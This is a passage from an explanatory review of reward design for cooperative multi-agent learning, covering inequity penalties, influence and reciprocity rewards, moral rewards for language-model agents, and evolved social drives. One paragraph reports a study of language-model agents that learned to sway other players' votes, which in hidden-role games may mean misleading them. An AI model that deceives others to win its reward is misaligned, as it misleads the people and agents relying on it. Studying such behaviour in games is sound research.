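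Hughes and colleagues describe both penalties as an early warning. An agent that strips a patch harms the group only later, when nothing grows back, and learners have trouble connecting an action with such a delayed result. But the agent gets ahead of the others immediately, so the guilt penalty or a fine arrives soon after the action. When the researchers delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup and the envy penalty in Harvest, the benefits disappeared.

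Both motives had drawbacks. In Harvest, the group lost a large part of its payoff to fines. In Cleanup, most of the group needed the guilt penalty, because selfish agents could easily exploit the guilty ones. An agent also feels guilty only when it is ahead of others. In a group of five, a defector that earns 1 more than each cooperator leads the other four by an average of 1 if they all cooperate, but by only 0.25 if just one does.

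Envy can also destroy payoffs without helping anyone. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, and one room held twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer agent's remaining apples. Agents with the envy penalty pressed it, although they gained no apples.

### Fairness combined with altruism

Two agents that both earn nothing are perfectly equal, so fairness alone is a poor guide. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined it with a prosocial weight α. For two agents with positive returns, their formula is:

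shaped return = [(1 − α) · (own return)^ρ + α · (partner's return)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, this is an ordinary weighted average. Lower values of ρ favor equality. With α at 0.5 and ρ at 0.5, returns of 8 and 8 give a shaped return of 8, while returns of 16 and 0 give only 4. An ordinary average would give 8 in both cases. The agents learn from returns, which include later payoffs, whereas the inequity penalties compare only what agents have already received.

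Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents on a harder version of Cleanup, in which half of all attempts to clean failed. With the combined motive, the pair's total payoff averaged 0.31 per step, compared with 0.18 for agents trained on their average payoff, 0.14 for agents with inequity penalties and 0.12 for selfish agents. Both agents cleaned in nine out of ten runs with the combined motive, two out of ten with inequity penalties and none with the other rewards.

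The two parts of the motive had different effects. A higher prosocial weight led the pair to clean more, but at the highest weights the agents divided the apples and the work very unequally. A lower ρ made both divisions more equal without changing total cleaning much. Wei and colleagues chose a prosocial weight of 0.7, above the limit of one half that Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend for a pair.

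In Harvest, pairs with the combined motive averaged 0.72 per step, compared with 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for agents with inequity penalties. This comparison used only one random seed, so it is weaker evidence than the ten runs in Cleanup. Even the selfish agents divided the apples almost equally, so fairness could make little difference.

### Populations that care to different degrees

McKee and colleagues tested whether groups do better when their members have different preferences. They gave each agent a target for how payoffs should be divided, expressed as an angle:

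θ = arctan(others' average payoff / own payoff)

internal reward = payoff − w · |target angle − θ|

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if its payoff equals the others' average, and 90° if the others get everything. Payoffs of 4 for the agent and an average of 3 for the others give 37°, and so do payoffs of 40 and 30. An agent with a target of 75° prefers the others to average about 3.7 times its own payoff.

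Each population had 30 agents, and five chosen at random played in each game. In uniform populations, every agent had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In mixed populations, the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°. The table shows the average total payoff, with a measure of equality in parentheses. Equality is 1 when all the agents earn the same positive amount and 0 when one agent gets everything.

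| Population | Harvest variant | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The uniform altruists earned high total payoffs but shared them very unequally. Every agent preferred the others to receive the payoff, but some agent had to receive it, and most agents specialized in helping while a few specialized in collecting apples. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found similar inequality in agents that learned from the whole group's payoffs. In every Cleanup solution with a total payoff above 20, at least one agent had a payoff of zero or less.

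The median agent's payoff was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones, at 27.8 versus 15.8 in the Harvest variant and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues credit the variety of preferences, but their comparison doesn't separate variety from the average level of concern for others. They had no uniform population at 75° to compare with their best mixed ones. The only average the two kinds of population share is 45°. The mixed populations had slightly higher totals there, but the difference was smaller than the variation among mixed populations.

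Another test provides some evidence that variety helps. In the Harvest variant, populations with a high average angle had higher median payoffs when their targets were more spread out. The corresponding effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant.

The researchers also examined one successful mixed population in each game. Agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch, and they stayed farther from other agents, which reduced the pressure on each patch. In Cleanup, they removed more waste and went to the river more often while they could still see apples.

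### A reward for changing what others do

Agents can't use any of these motives without seeing one another's payoffs. Jaques and colleagues avoided this by rewarding an agent for its effect on the others' actions. For each other agent j, the reward is

influence = D_KL[ p(j's action, given what this agent did) ‖ p(j's action, averaged over what this agent might have done) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 if they are the same. The agent's internal reward is a weighted sum of its payoff and its influence on all the other agents.

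Suppose agent B cleans with probability 0.9 if agent A stands still and 0.1 if A walks towards the field. If A does each half the time, B cleans half the time on average. When A stands still, its influence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and it is the same when A walks towards the field. The formula therefore rewards A equally for getting B to clean and for getting B to stop.

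Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may influence one another in ways that don't help cooperation, but in their experiments the influence was often useful. In one game, an agent could open a box in which another agent was trapped, or eat from an endless supply of apples. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. Opening the box greatly changed what the trapped agent could do, and because the apples never ran out, the freed agent didn't reduce its rescuer's supply.

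In Cleanup, one agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Agents that couldn't see the field could therefore tell from its movements whether apples had grown.

Jaques and colleagues also let agents send symbols to one another. The influence reward trained only the messages. Each agent learned its actions from its own payoff, so it had no reason to respond to useless messages. Agents that were more open to influence tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The researchers note that this may depend on repeated meetings, where agents can stop listening to one that sends false messages.

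In a third version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used those predictions to calculate its influence, so it didn't need access to their policies. The table compares total payoffs at the end of training with those of selfish agents and with Hughes and colleagues' results for inequity penalties.

| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity penalties | 275 | 750 |
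| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat selfish learning in both games, but none beat the inequity penalties in both. Group totals can also be misleading. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to pick apples, and the total rose because one fewer agent was stripping the patches. Jaques and colleagues excluded those runs.

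A designer can make an influence reward more specific by stating which change it rewards. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes agents that played games such as Avalon, in which players have hidden roles. The agents learned to sway other players' votes and decisions about teams when the reward explicitly included the intended effect, which in such games may be to mislead.

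### Returning help and harm

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) measures an agent's influence by the effect of its actions on its partner's expected return. Like COMA, the method compares the result of an action with the average over the actions the agent might have taken. The influence is positive if the action helped the partner more than average and negative if it helped less.

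Each "Reciprocator" keeps a balance with its partner and receives a shaping term for paying it off:

new balance = old balance + (partner's influence on the agent) − (agent's influence on the partner)

shaping term = old balance × (agent's influence on the partner)

If the balance is 0 and the partner raises the agent's expected return by 2, the balance becomes 2. If the agent then raises the partner's expected return by 1, it receives a shaping term of 2, and the balance falls to 1 provided the partner has no further effect on it. Lowering the partner's expected return by 1 would instead give a shaping term of −2. If the partner had started by doing harm, the balance would be negative and the agent would earn a positive shaping term for harming it in return. The agent can do this with the game's ordinary actions, so it needs no fining beam.

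Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where a score near −1 indicates mutual cooperation and one near −2 indicates mutual defection. Two ordinary learners playing each other scored −1.98 each. When an ordinary learner played a Reciprocator, both scored about −1. Reciprocators were also hard to exploit. MFOS, a method that practices against an opponent over many training runs, scored −0.65 against an ordinary learner, which scored −1.88. Against a Reciprocator, MFOS scored −0.98, only slightly better than the Reciprocator's −1.06.

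Reciprocators also played Coins, a game in which two agents each have their own color of coin. An agent earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2. Agents that pick up every coin they find average 0. Two Reciprocators soon learned to leave each other's coins alone, and a Reciprocator could also lead an ordinary learner to prefer coins of the learner's own color.

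The motive can fade once an ordinary learner cooperates every time. The learner's action then always matches its average action, so its measured influence falls to 0 and it earns no further credit for cooperating. The Reciprocator starts to exploit the learner for the extra payoff. The learner responds by defecting more, its influence reappears in the balance, and the Reciprocator returns to cooperation. Zhou and colleagues saw these cycles in a version of the game where the agents learned from sampled rounds.

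### Moral rules for language models

Researchers can also train language models with social rewards. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small open model, Gemma2-2b-it, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt showed the payoffs and the last round's moves, with the actions labeled "action1" and "action2" to make the model less likely to rely on descriptions of the game in its training data. Its opponent was either another learning model or tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move.

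The main experiments compared four rewards:

- **Selfish:** the agent's own payoff.
- **Utilitarian:** the sum of both payoffs.
- **Deontological:** a penalty for defecting after the opponent cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- **Combined:** the agent's own payoff, minus the same penalty.

The utilitarian reward led Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper to cooperate while its partner defected. The deontological rule lets an agent defect against a defector. But it does not favor mutual cooperation over lasting mutual defection, because two agents that always defect never break the rule and so receive the same reward, 0, as two that always cooperate. The combined reward favors mutual cooperation, which gives each agent 3, over mutual defection, which gives each 1.

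The models learned strategies that matched their moral rewards. A model that had first learned to play selfishly could unlearn this when the researchers switched it to a moral reward. This could help repair language-model agents like those Piche and colleagues observed, which became greedy after training on their own payoffs.

### What each motive requires

The motives differ in what an agent has to know about the others and in how it can respond to a selfish one.

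| Motive | What the agent must observe | Does it need a way to punish? |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt penalty | Others' payoffs | No |
| Envy penalty | Others' payoffs | Yes, a fine in Harvest |
| Altruism with fairness | Others' payoffs | No |
| Target angle | Others' payoffs | No |
| Influence | Others' actions, and their policies or a model of them | No |
| Reciprocity | The full state and everyone's actions and payoffs | Yes, but ordinary actions are enough |
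| Deontological rule | The opponent's previous move | No, but it permits defection against a defector |

A designer who trains all the agents in a simulator can supply any of this information. It is harder to obtain when the agents have different owners and keep learning after release, because an owner may keep an agent's payoffs private or report them falsely. The influence reward and the deontological rule avoid this problem because they depend only on what the other agents do.

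Agents that can't punish depend on the others being cooperative too. Wei and colleagues report that their agents tended not to fine free riders, though the game allowed it. Zhou and colleagues make a similar criticism of inequity penalties and other motives that only restrain the agent that has them. But inequity penalties include envy, which led agents to fine others in Harvest. Reciprocity seems a better compromise than envy because it rewards help as well as harm and limits both through the balance. Zhou and colleagues tested it only with two players, though, and it may be harder to tell whom to repay in a group of five.

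There is less evidence that any motive works outside the game researchers tuned it for. Guilt was most useful in Cleanup and envy in Harvest, so a designer would have to know what kind of dilemma the agents face before choosing a penalty. The other motives tested on these games improved results in both, but researchers adjusted the motives' settings for each game. Jaques and colleagues, for example, got the best results for influence through actions with one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest, and Wei and colleagues set ρ to 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest. Agents in both studies also learned each game separately, so the results don't show whether an agent that cooperates in one game would cooperate in the other.

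Tennant and colleagues tested their models on games they had not trained on, and some of the moral strategies carried over. But the new games were also small tables of payoffs, and An and Du (2025) argue in *MoralReason* that they were too similar to the training game to establish general moral learning. They instead trained a language model on written moral dilemmas, rewarding both its choices and its reasoning. On dilemmas it had not seen, its score for following the chosen ethical theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another language model supplied the answers that counted as correct.

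Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that moral training in the Prisoner's Dilemma helped a larger model keep making ethical choices under pressure in written scenarios. But the training also lowered the model's accuracy on a standard ethics test by about 11 percentage points. In both these scenarios and An and Du's dilemmas, a single model chose between written options, so neither shows whether several trained agents would cooperate when sharing a river or an orchard.

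## How do animals come by their rewards, and can agents' rewards be evolved the same way?

A designer who gives agents a guilt penalty or a prosocial weight chooses their rewards by hand. Natural selection produced the rewards of animals, and many species hunt together, share food and raise young. Some researchers have tried to find rewards for artificial agents through a similar process of variation and selection.

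### Rewards an animal is born with, and rewards it learns

Food, water and warmth are primary rewards, which animals find rewarding without having to learn to. A secondary reward becomes rewarding because it regularly comes with a primary reward. If a light always comes on just before food arrives, a hungry rat will eventually press a lever just to turn on the light. Similarly, in Q-learning, the value of a reward spreads back to the states that lead to it, and the agent then seeks out those states too.

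In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that all primary rewards come from reducing a bodily need, such as hunger or thirst, and that anything else an animal works for is a secondary reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes observations that this theory could not easily explain. In 1950, Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any outside reward. Hungry rats sometimes explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to do so. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window.

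Exploration, like food, seems to be a primary reward, although it satisfies no immediate bodily need. Singh and colleagues give two reasons why most psychologists rejected the idea that it is a secondary reward, learned because exploring often leads animals to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such an association. A secondary reward also loses its effect unless the primary reward keeps following it, while the chance to explore stays rewarding by itself.

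### The reward signal comes from inside

An animal's brain produces its reward signals, whereas diagrams of reinforcement learning usually show the reward arriving from the environment along with the state. When a mouse senses light and odor from a piece of cheese, its brain combines this information with the state of its body to produce a reward signal. Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that the signal for food depends on how full the animal is. A curiosity signal likewise depends on an outside event and on how well the animal could predict it.

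Singh and colleagues therefore redrew the diagram, dividing the environment into an external part and an internal one. The internal part contains the critic, which evaluates behavior and issues the reward signal. The learning agent is then only part of the animal. It receives signals and makes decisions, while the muscles that carry them out belong to its environment. The mathematics of learning stays the same, but the critic is now part of the animal, so natural selection can change it. For example, a mouse whose brain rewarded it for eating gravel would leave few offspring.

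### Fitness as the test of a reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto turned this idea into a search problem in 2009, and the 2010 paper developed it further. A fitness function F gives a number to an agent's whole lifetime, such as the amount of food it ate. The best reward function is

r* = the reward function r that maximizes the expected value of F(h)

Here h is the history of an agent that spends its lifetime learning from r in a randomly chosen environment. Liu and colleagues later used guidance rewards to extend this approach to teams. For a single animal, fitness replaces the designer's objective.

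One candidate for r is fitness itself, in which case an agent judged by how much it eats is rewarded only for eating. In both simulations by Singh and colleagues, other reward functions led to more eating.

The first experiment took place on a six-by-six grid with walls and two boxes, placed at random in two of the four corners. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened a box, it had one step to eat before the food escaped. The open box then closed with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent was full for one step after eating and hungry the rest of the time. It learned by Q-learning, and its fitness was the number of times it ate.

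In the harder version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a reward to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. The table compares the best of these with the best that rewarded only eating.

| State of the agent and the boxes | Best reward function | Best reward for eating alone |
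|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box just opening | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, otherwise | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward function gave a hungry agent 0.04 more reward for opening a box than for anything else it could do, whether or not the box held food. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and learned where they were and how to reach them before any food appeared.

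The two kinds of agent also ate differently. An agent rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed, which took 10 steps on average. An agent with the best reward function ran back and forth between the boxes, which took fewer than 10 steps per trip on average. But some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, and those agents often failed to stop and eat.

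In the second simulation, a worm appeared at the end of one of three short corridors. After the agent ate it, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could see a worm only when standing on the same square, and it planned with a learned model that took no account of where it had already looked. The researchers let the reward combine eating with an exploration bonus like the one Liu and colleagues later used, except that this bonus grew with the time since the agent had last taken the same action in the same place.

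| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating alone | 1.1 |
| None (the agent moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating × 0.147 + bonus × 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating did worse than one that moved at random. Its model kept predicting food where it had eaten before, so the agent usually got stuck after one worm. The bonus kept the agent searching the corridors in turn, and the best reward function weighted the bonus almost seven times as heavily as eating.

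A potential-based bonus could not have produced these results. In the box simulation, it would have been equivalent to setting different starting Q-values, which the agent would have unlearned during its 10,000 steps without food. The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged also does little for an agent that dies before it finds that policy, or can't represent it. Singh and colleagues accept that a simple reward for fitness would be enough for an agent with unlimited time, a stable environment and a good enough picture of its situation, and the evolved rewards compensate for the lack of these conditions.

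The simulations also show which knowledge belongs in a reward function. Food was always in a closed box, so a reward for opening boxes was useful in every lifetime. The boxes' locations changed from one lifetime to the next, so each agent had to learn them for itself.

### Care, company and approval

Animals also find it rewarding to help or simply be near others, which is harder to explain because the benefit may go to somebody else. Parental care is the easiest case, since a parent's young carry copies of its genes. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when helping a relative pays in evolutionary terms. A gene for helping spreads if

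relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Relatedness is one half for a parent and child or for two full siblings, and one eighth for cousins. The rule resembles a prosocial weight. An agent that puts weight α on another's payoff and 1 − α on its own helps when α × benefit is greater than (1 − α) × cost. The two conditions match when α = relatedness / (1 + relatedness), which is one third for a full sibling and one ninth for a cousin.

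Mice seem to need company much as they need food. *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis* (2023) found two groups of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that also regulates hunger and thirst. One group was active while a mouse was isolated and drove it to seek company. The other was active when the mouse rejoined its companions and produced something like fullness. The mice needed touch to satisfy their need for company. The study's 2025 journal version notes that living in groups lowers the risk from predators and saves energy. A mouse can feel another mouse touching it, but it can't directly detect a lower lifetime risk from predators.

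Approval is harder to trace to a simple cue. In *Social drives 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) tries to explain it along with several other human social motives. He thinks a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces four kinds of reward. Which one a person feels depends on whether the circuit classes someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that other person is thinking about them.

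| | Not thinking about me | Thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval: being liked or admired feels good |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: their suffering feels good | Provocation: picking a fight feels good |

A circuit built by genes can't contain a concept like "my friend is in trouble abroad", which a person has to learn. Byrnes gives the example of a spider: genes can specify a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that a person knows is behind the sofa. If a spider felt bad only when seen, a person would feel better after closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to predict when the detector will fire, and that these predictions also trigger reward signals. By the same mechanism, a friend's suffering can feel bad even when the friend is far away.

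The theory also predicts ways that sympathy can fail. Since another person's suffering feels bad, people can get relief by helping, but also by looking away, deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, or persuading themselves that the person is fine. Sympathy can also attach to things that don't need it, such as teddy bears. Byrnes thinks approval partly counteracts the temptation to look away, because people like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

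Little direct evidence supports the circuit itself. In a discussion of *Social drives 2*, a sequel to the post, Byrnes says that the neurons separating friends from enemies are, as far as he knows, "not yet known to science". In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he calls for experimental data to ground his "armchair hypothesizing". The mouse study supports the general idea that groups of neurons in the hypothalamus can drive social behavior, but it doesn't test his four kinds of reward.

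### When the caregiver leaves

Much of what people value varies between cultures, so genes can't specify all of it. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that, since early in human history, approval and disapproval have passed on norms by acting as reinforcement and punishment. This leaves open how people behave when nobody is there to approve.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built a simple model of the problem. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. Each move forward reduced its reward by 0.045, and a simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. An ordinary learner soon stopped going to the square, since moving now only reduced its reward.

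A second agent also stored the caregiver's rewards and used them to train a neural network that predicted the reward for any action in any state. After the caregiver left, the agent learned from the network's predictions instead and kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

The network also helped in new surroundings. When agents trained with one obstacle were moved to grids with five, those that kept learning from the network did significantly better than those that stopped learning. Their results didn't differ significantly from those of agents that still received the caregiver's actual rewards.

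In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the square. A boulder blocked the second player's path, and only the agent could move it. After the caregiver left, the agent with the network kept clearing the path, while the agent without it stopped. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a caregiver might naturally praise the agent for moving the boulder instead. A simple learner would then learn to value moving boulders, whether or not this helped anyone.

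The internalized reward had to be accurate. When the researchers trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the network mistakenly rewarded.

This internalized reward is learned, like a secondary reward, but it doesn't fade when the primary reward stops, because the network learns only while the caregiver is present. Human values may not work this way. Byrnes argues that reward signals continually update people's desires, which disappear if they no longer predict reward. On this view, a person stays honest when alone because an innate drive still rewards honesty. Even when people are sure nobody will find out, they may feel a little of what they would feel if somebody did. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's results show that a stored copy of the caregiver's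 rewards is enough to preserve a behavior, but not that human brains contain such a copy.

### Sharing another agent's hunger

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave agents bodily needs and tested what it takes for one to feed another. Their agents learned from homeostatic rewards, which depend on how far the body is from a desired state. If D is the size of that gap, called the drive, the reward for a step is

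reward = β × (D before the step − D after it)

where β is a positive constant. This looks like a potential-based term with the discount factor left out. In ordinary shaping that would be a mistake, because it draws the agent to high-potential states, but here it is the purpose, since those are the states in which the body is healthy. With the discount factor included, the rewards would cancel and leave the agent with nothing to learn.

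The first experiment was based on brown capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach the food. At each step, one agent, the possessor, either ate or passed food to a partner that could not get food on its own. Each agent's energy was high or low. High energy became low with probability 0.1 per step, and only food restored it. The game ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row.

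Possessors that learned from their own drive alone rarely shared. The same was true of possessors that could also see their partner's energy. Possessors did learn to share when their drive included half of their partner's:

D = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

The drive was about 3.00 at low energy and 0.05 at high energy. With β set to 1, a hungry possessor therefore earned 2.95 by eating and half as much by feeding a hungry partner. If both were hungry, it did better by eating first and then sharing. This coupling gives the partner one third of the total weight, which happens to match Hamilton's rule for a full sibling.

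Possessors that shared their partner's drive but couldn't see its energy passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it. Those that could also see its energy passed food mostly when the partner needed it. Seeing the partner's energy therefore made help more efficient but didn't motivate it.

That last result follows almost directly from the design. An agent whose reward ignores its partner has no reason to feed it, however much it knows. The game ended for a possessor whose partner starved, but a longer game would have brought no extra reward, because each recovery from hunger only made up for an earlier loss. The experiments are more informative about whether agents can learn to help over longer distances, and without direct access to a partner's condition.

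In one extension, the possessor had to carry food across a row of five squares. In another, both agents moved around a field, and an agent that ran very low on energy couldn't move until the other fed it. In both cases, only agents with coupled drives learned to help.

Yoshida and Man then hid the partner's energy and had each agent display five numbers instead, a kind of facial expression that a fixed network computed from the agent's energy. The possessor learned to estimate its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same method to its partner's. In the row of squares, pairs survived for an average of 2,812 steps when the possessor both saw this estimate and shared the estimated drive, but only 342 when it saw the estimate without sharing the drive. The method relies on both agents having the same link between energy and expression, as members of one species might, so it would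 be less reliable between agents built differently.

### Evolving a social reward

In these experiments the researchers chose the coupling and its strength. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) instead evolved the social part of the reward through selection. They used Cleanup and Harvest, the two games on which Hughes and colleagues had tested inequity penalties. Each agent learned a policy from an internal reward that stayed fixed during the agent's lifetime and evolved over many games.

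The researchers trained a population of 50 agents. Each game had five players and lasted 1,000 steps, and 500 games ran at once. An agent's internal reward was its payoff plus the output of a small neural network. The network's inputs were running totals of all five players' payoffs, like those in Hughes and colleagues' inequity penalties. It had only two hidden units and 14 adjustable numbers, but it could raise an agent's reward when others did well, or apply something like an inequity penalty.

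Selection was based on payoffs, not internal rewards. After a trial period, low-scoring agents copied more successful ones, with small random changes to the numbers in the reward network. Without reward networks, the groups' total payoff was about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what five agents get by picking apples as fast as they can.

The researchers compared three ways of evolving the networks:

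- **Individual networks in random groups:** Each agent had its own network, and its own payoff determined whether the network survived. The results were no better than without a network in Cleanup, and only moderately better in Harvest.
- **Individual networks in sorted groups:** Agents that had recently cooperated played with other cooperators, and defectors played with defectors. The groups achieved very high payoffs. Sorting agents that had no reward networks didn't help.
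- **Shared networks in random groups:** All five players in a game used the same reward network, drawn from a separate population of networks. The group's total payoff determined which networks survived, while each agent's policy still survived according to its own payoff. These groups did as well as the sorted ones, and as well as agents with hand-designed inequity penalties.

A simplified example shows why the first method failed. Suppose an altruistic network makes an agent give up 10 apples a game so that each of its four companions gains 10. If half of the 50 agents are altruists, an altruist in a random group gains an average of 9.6 apples overall, and a selfish agent gains 20.4. Both receive about the same amount of help, but only the altruist gives up apples. The altruistic networks therefore die out, even though members of a group of five altruists would gain 30 apples each and members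 of a selfish group would gain none.

Sorting lets altruists keep the benefits of their help among themselves, but it requires a reliable sign of who cooperates. Wang and colleagues used the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning or, in Harvest, how far its payoff fell below the group's average. A shared network needs no such sign because no agent in the group can have a more selfish reward than the others. An altruistic network therefore competes only with the networks of other groups, and its group's higher total payoff gives it an advantage.

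Different rewards evolved in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two hidden units had almost no influence, and Wang and colleagues think it was enough for agents to find others' payoffs rewarding. In Harvest, both units mattered and had opposite effects, perhaps because agents also had to discourage others from taking too many apples. This fits Hughes and colleagues' finding, using hand-designed rewards, that guilt worked better in Cleanup and envy in Harvest.

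For all these networks, Wang and colleagues assumed that every agent could see everyone's payoffs exactly, so that they could study evolution separately from the quality of the signals. They suggest that later experiments could use noisy signals, like smiles and frowns, or even allow deception. They also tried networks that used the payoffs other agents expected in the future, but these were less stable, probably because the agents first had to learn to predict well.

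### Soccer players judged by results

Selection in sorted or shared form produced rewards that made agents help one another. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) got teamwork from rewards that had no term for teammates. They trained 32 simulated soccer players in two-a-side matches, choosing all four players at random for each match. A player received internal reward for moving towards the ball, for the ball moving towards the opponents' goal, for scoring, and for not conceding.

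Each player had its own weights for these rewards. If a player's expected chance of beating another fell below 47%, it could copy the stronger player's policy and weights, with some random changes. In versions with separate discount factors, selection also adjusted how far ahead the player looked for each reward.

At first, the players ran straight at the ball. This made early learning easier, but teammates crowded around the ball. The weight on the reward for chasing the ball then fell quickly, and players came to look only a short way ahead for that reward, but further and further ahead for scoring and conceding. The penalty for conceding shrank towards zero early on and grew again later, so the players learned to attack before they learned to defend.

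As training continued, teammates spread out more. Passes of over 10 meters became as common as interceptions over that distance, although the total number of passes stayed about the same. In one test, a player with the ball faced two opponents, with a teammate to the left or right. Early in training, the player always tried to dribble past the opponents, but later it often passed, depending on where the teammate stood.

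Individual selection with random grouping had failed in Wang and colleagues' games, but it worked here because teammates won or lost together, so a player that helped its team couldn't lose out to its own teammate. A player could still win because it was lucky in its partners, but with random partners that luck averages out over many matches.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the teamwork came from evolving the weights rather than from having the extra rewards at all, because the researchers compared teams with and without shaping after they had already introduced evolution.

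### How far the comparison with animals goes

The comparison is a good reason to reward simple cues that an agent can detect, and to choose among those cues by their results. Mice respond to touch, the box-opening agents to a half-open box, and the soccer players to the ball's speed. Each cue helped limited learners achieve the final goal, even though it was not the goal itself.

But the search is limited to the cues that the designer supplies. If Singh and colleagues had left the state of the boxes out of the reward function, they could never have found a reward for play. The search also takes a lot of computation. Testing 54,000 reward functions over 200 lifetimes each takes 10.8 million lifetimes, for one agent in a small grid. Singh and colleagues still consider it good advice not to guess which hints about how to do a task to build into a reward. Their own hints worked because an extensive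 search had selected them.

Natural selection also doesn't optimize for a joint outcome. Genes spread if they leave more copies than their rivals, even when the group suffers. The closest of Wang and colleagues' three methods to this, individual networks in random groups, produced little cooperation. Altruism evolved only when the researchers sorted the agents into groups or selected networks by the group's total. Animals have partial substitutes for these methods, such as living among relatives, but biologists disagree about how much selection between groups contributes. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared network may be more like a cultural norm, which can spread because groups that follow it do well.

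A designer can select for a team objective without waiting for relatives to live together, as natural selection would require. Wang and colleagues' agents also inherited what earlier agents had learned, which animals can't do through their genes. These differences weaken the simulations as explanations of animal cooperation, but they don't count against the methods as engineering.

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that human social instincts seem to prove that some reward functions don't produce ruthless agents. But by his own account, the same circuit that rewards sympathy also rewards people for their enemies' suffering, so copying human drives wholesale would copy both. A designer would need to know which parts of the circuit produce kindness, and in what circumstances.

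An evolved reward is also suited to the surroundings in which it evolved. In Singh and colleagues' second simulation, a strong reward for doing something new helped because the worms kept moving and the agent couldn't see them. If the worms stayed in one place, the same reward would keep driving the agent away from its food. Unlike an animal, which can't replace its innate drives when its surroundings change, a designer can keep selecting rewards, as Liu, Lever and colleagues did while their players improved. This works only where somebody can still measure the results the rewards are supposed to produce.

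## Can the reward inside an agent be separated from the payoff outside it?

Choosing rewards by their results only makes sense if somebody can tell the results from the rewards. In a simulated orchard this looks easy, because the designer wrote both numbers into the program. But there is a short argument that the line between them is arbitrary:

1. A learner responds only to its total internal reward.
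2. Many different splits into payoff and shaping term give the same total.
3. So neither the learner nor its behavior in one game reveals which split is the right one.

### Three games that look the same from inside

The table shows three games and the prosocial weight of the agents that play them. The last row is the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section.

| Prosocial weight | Payoff when both cooperate | Lone cooperator's payoff | Lone defector's payoff | Payoff when both defect |
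|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

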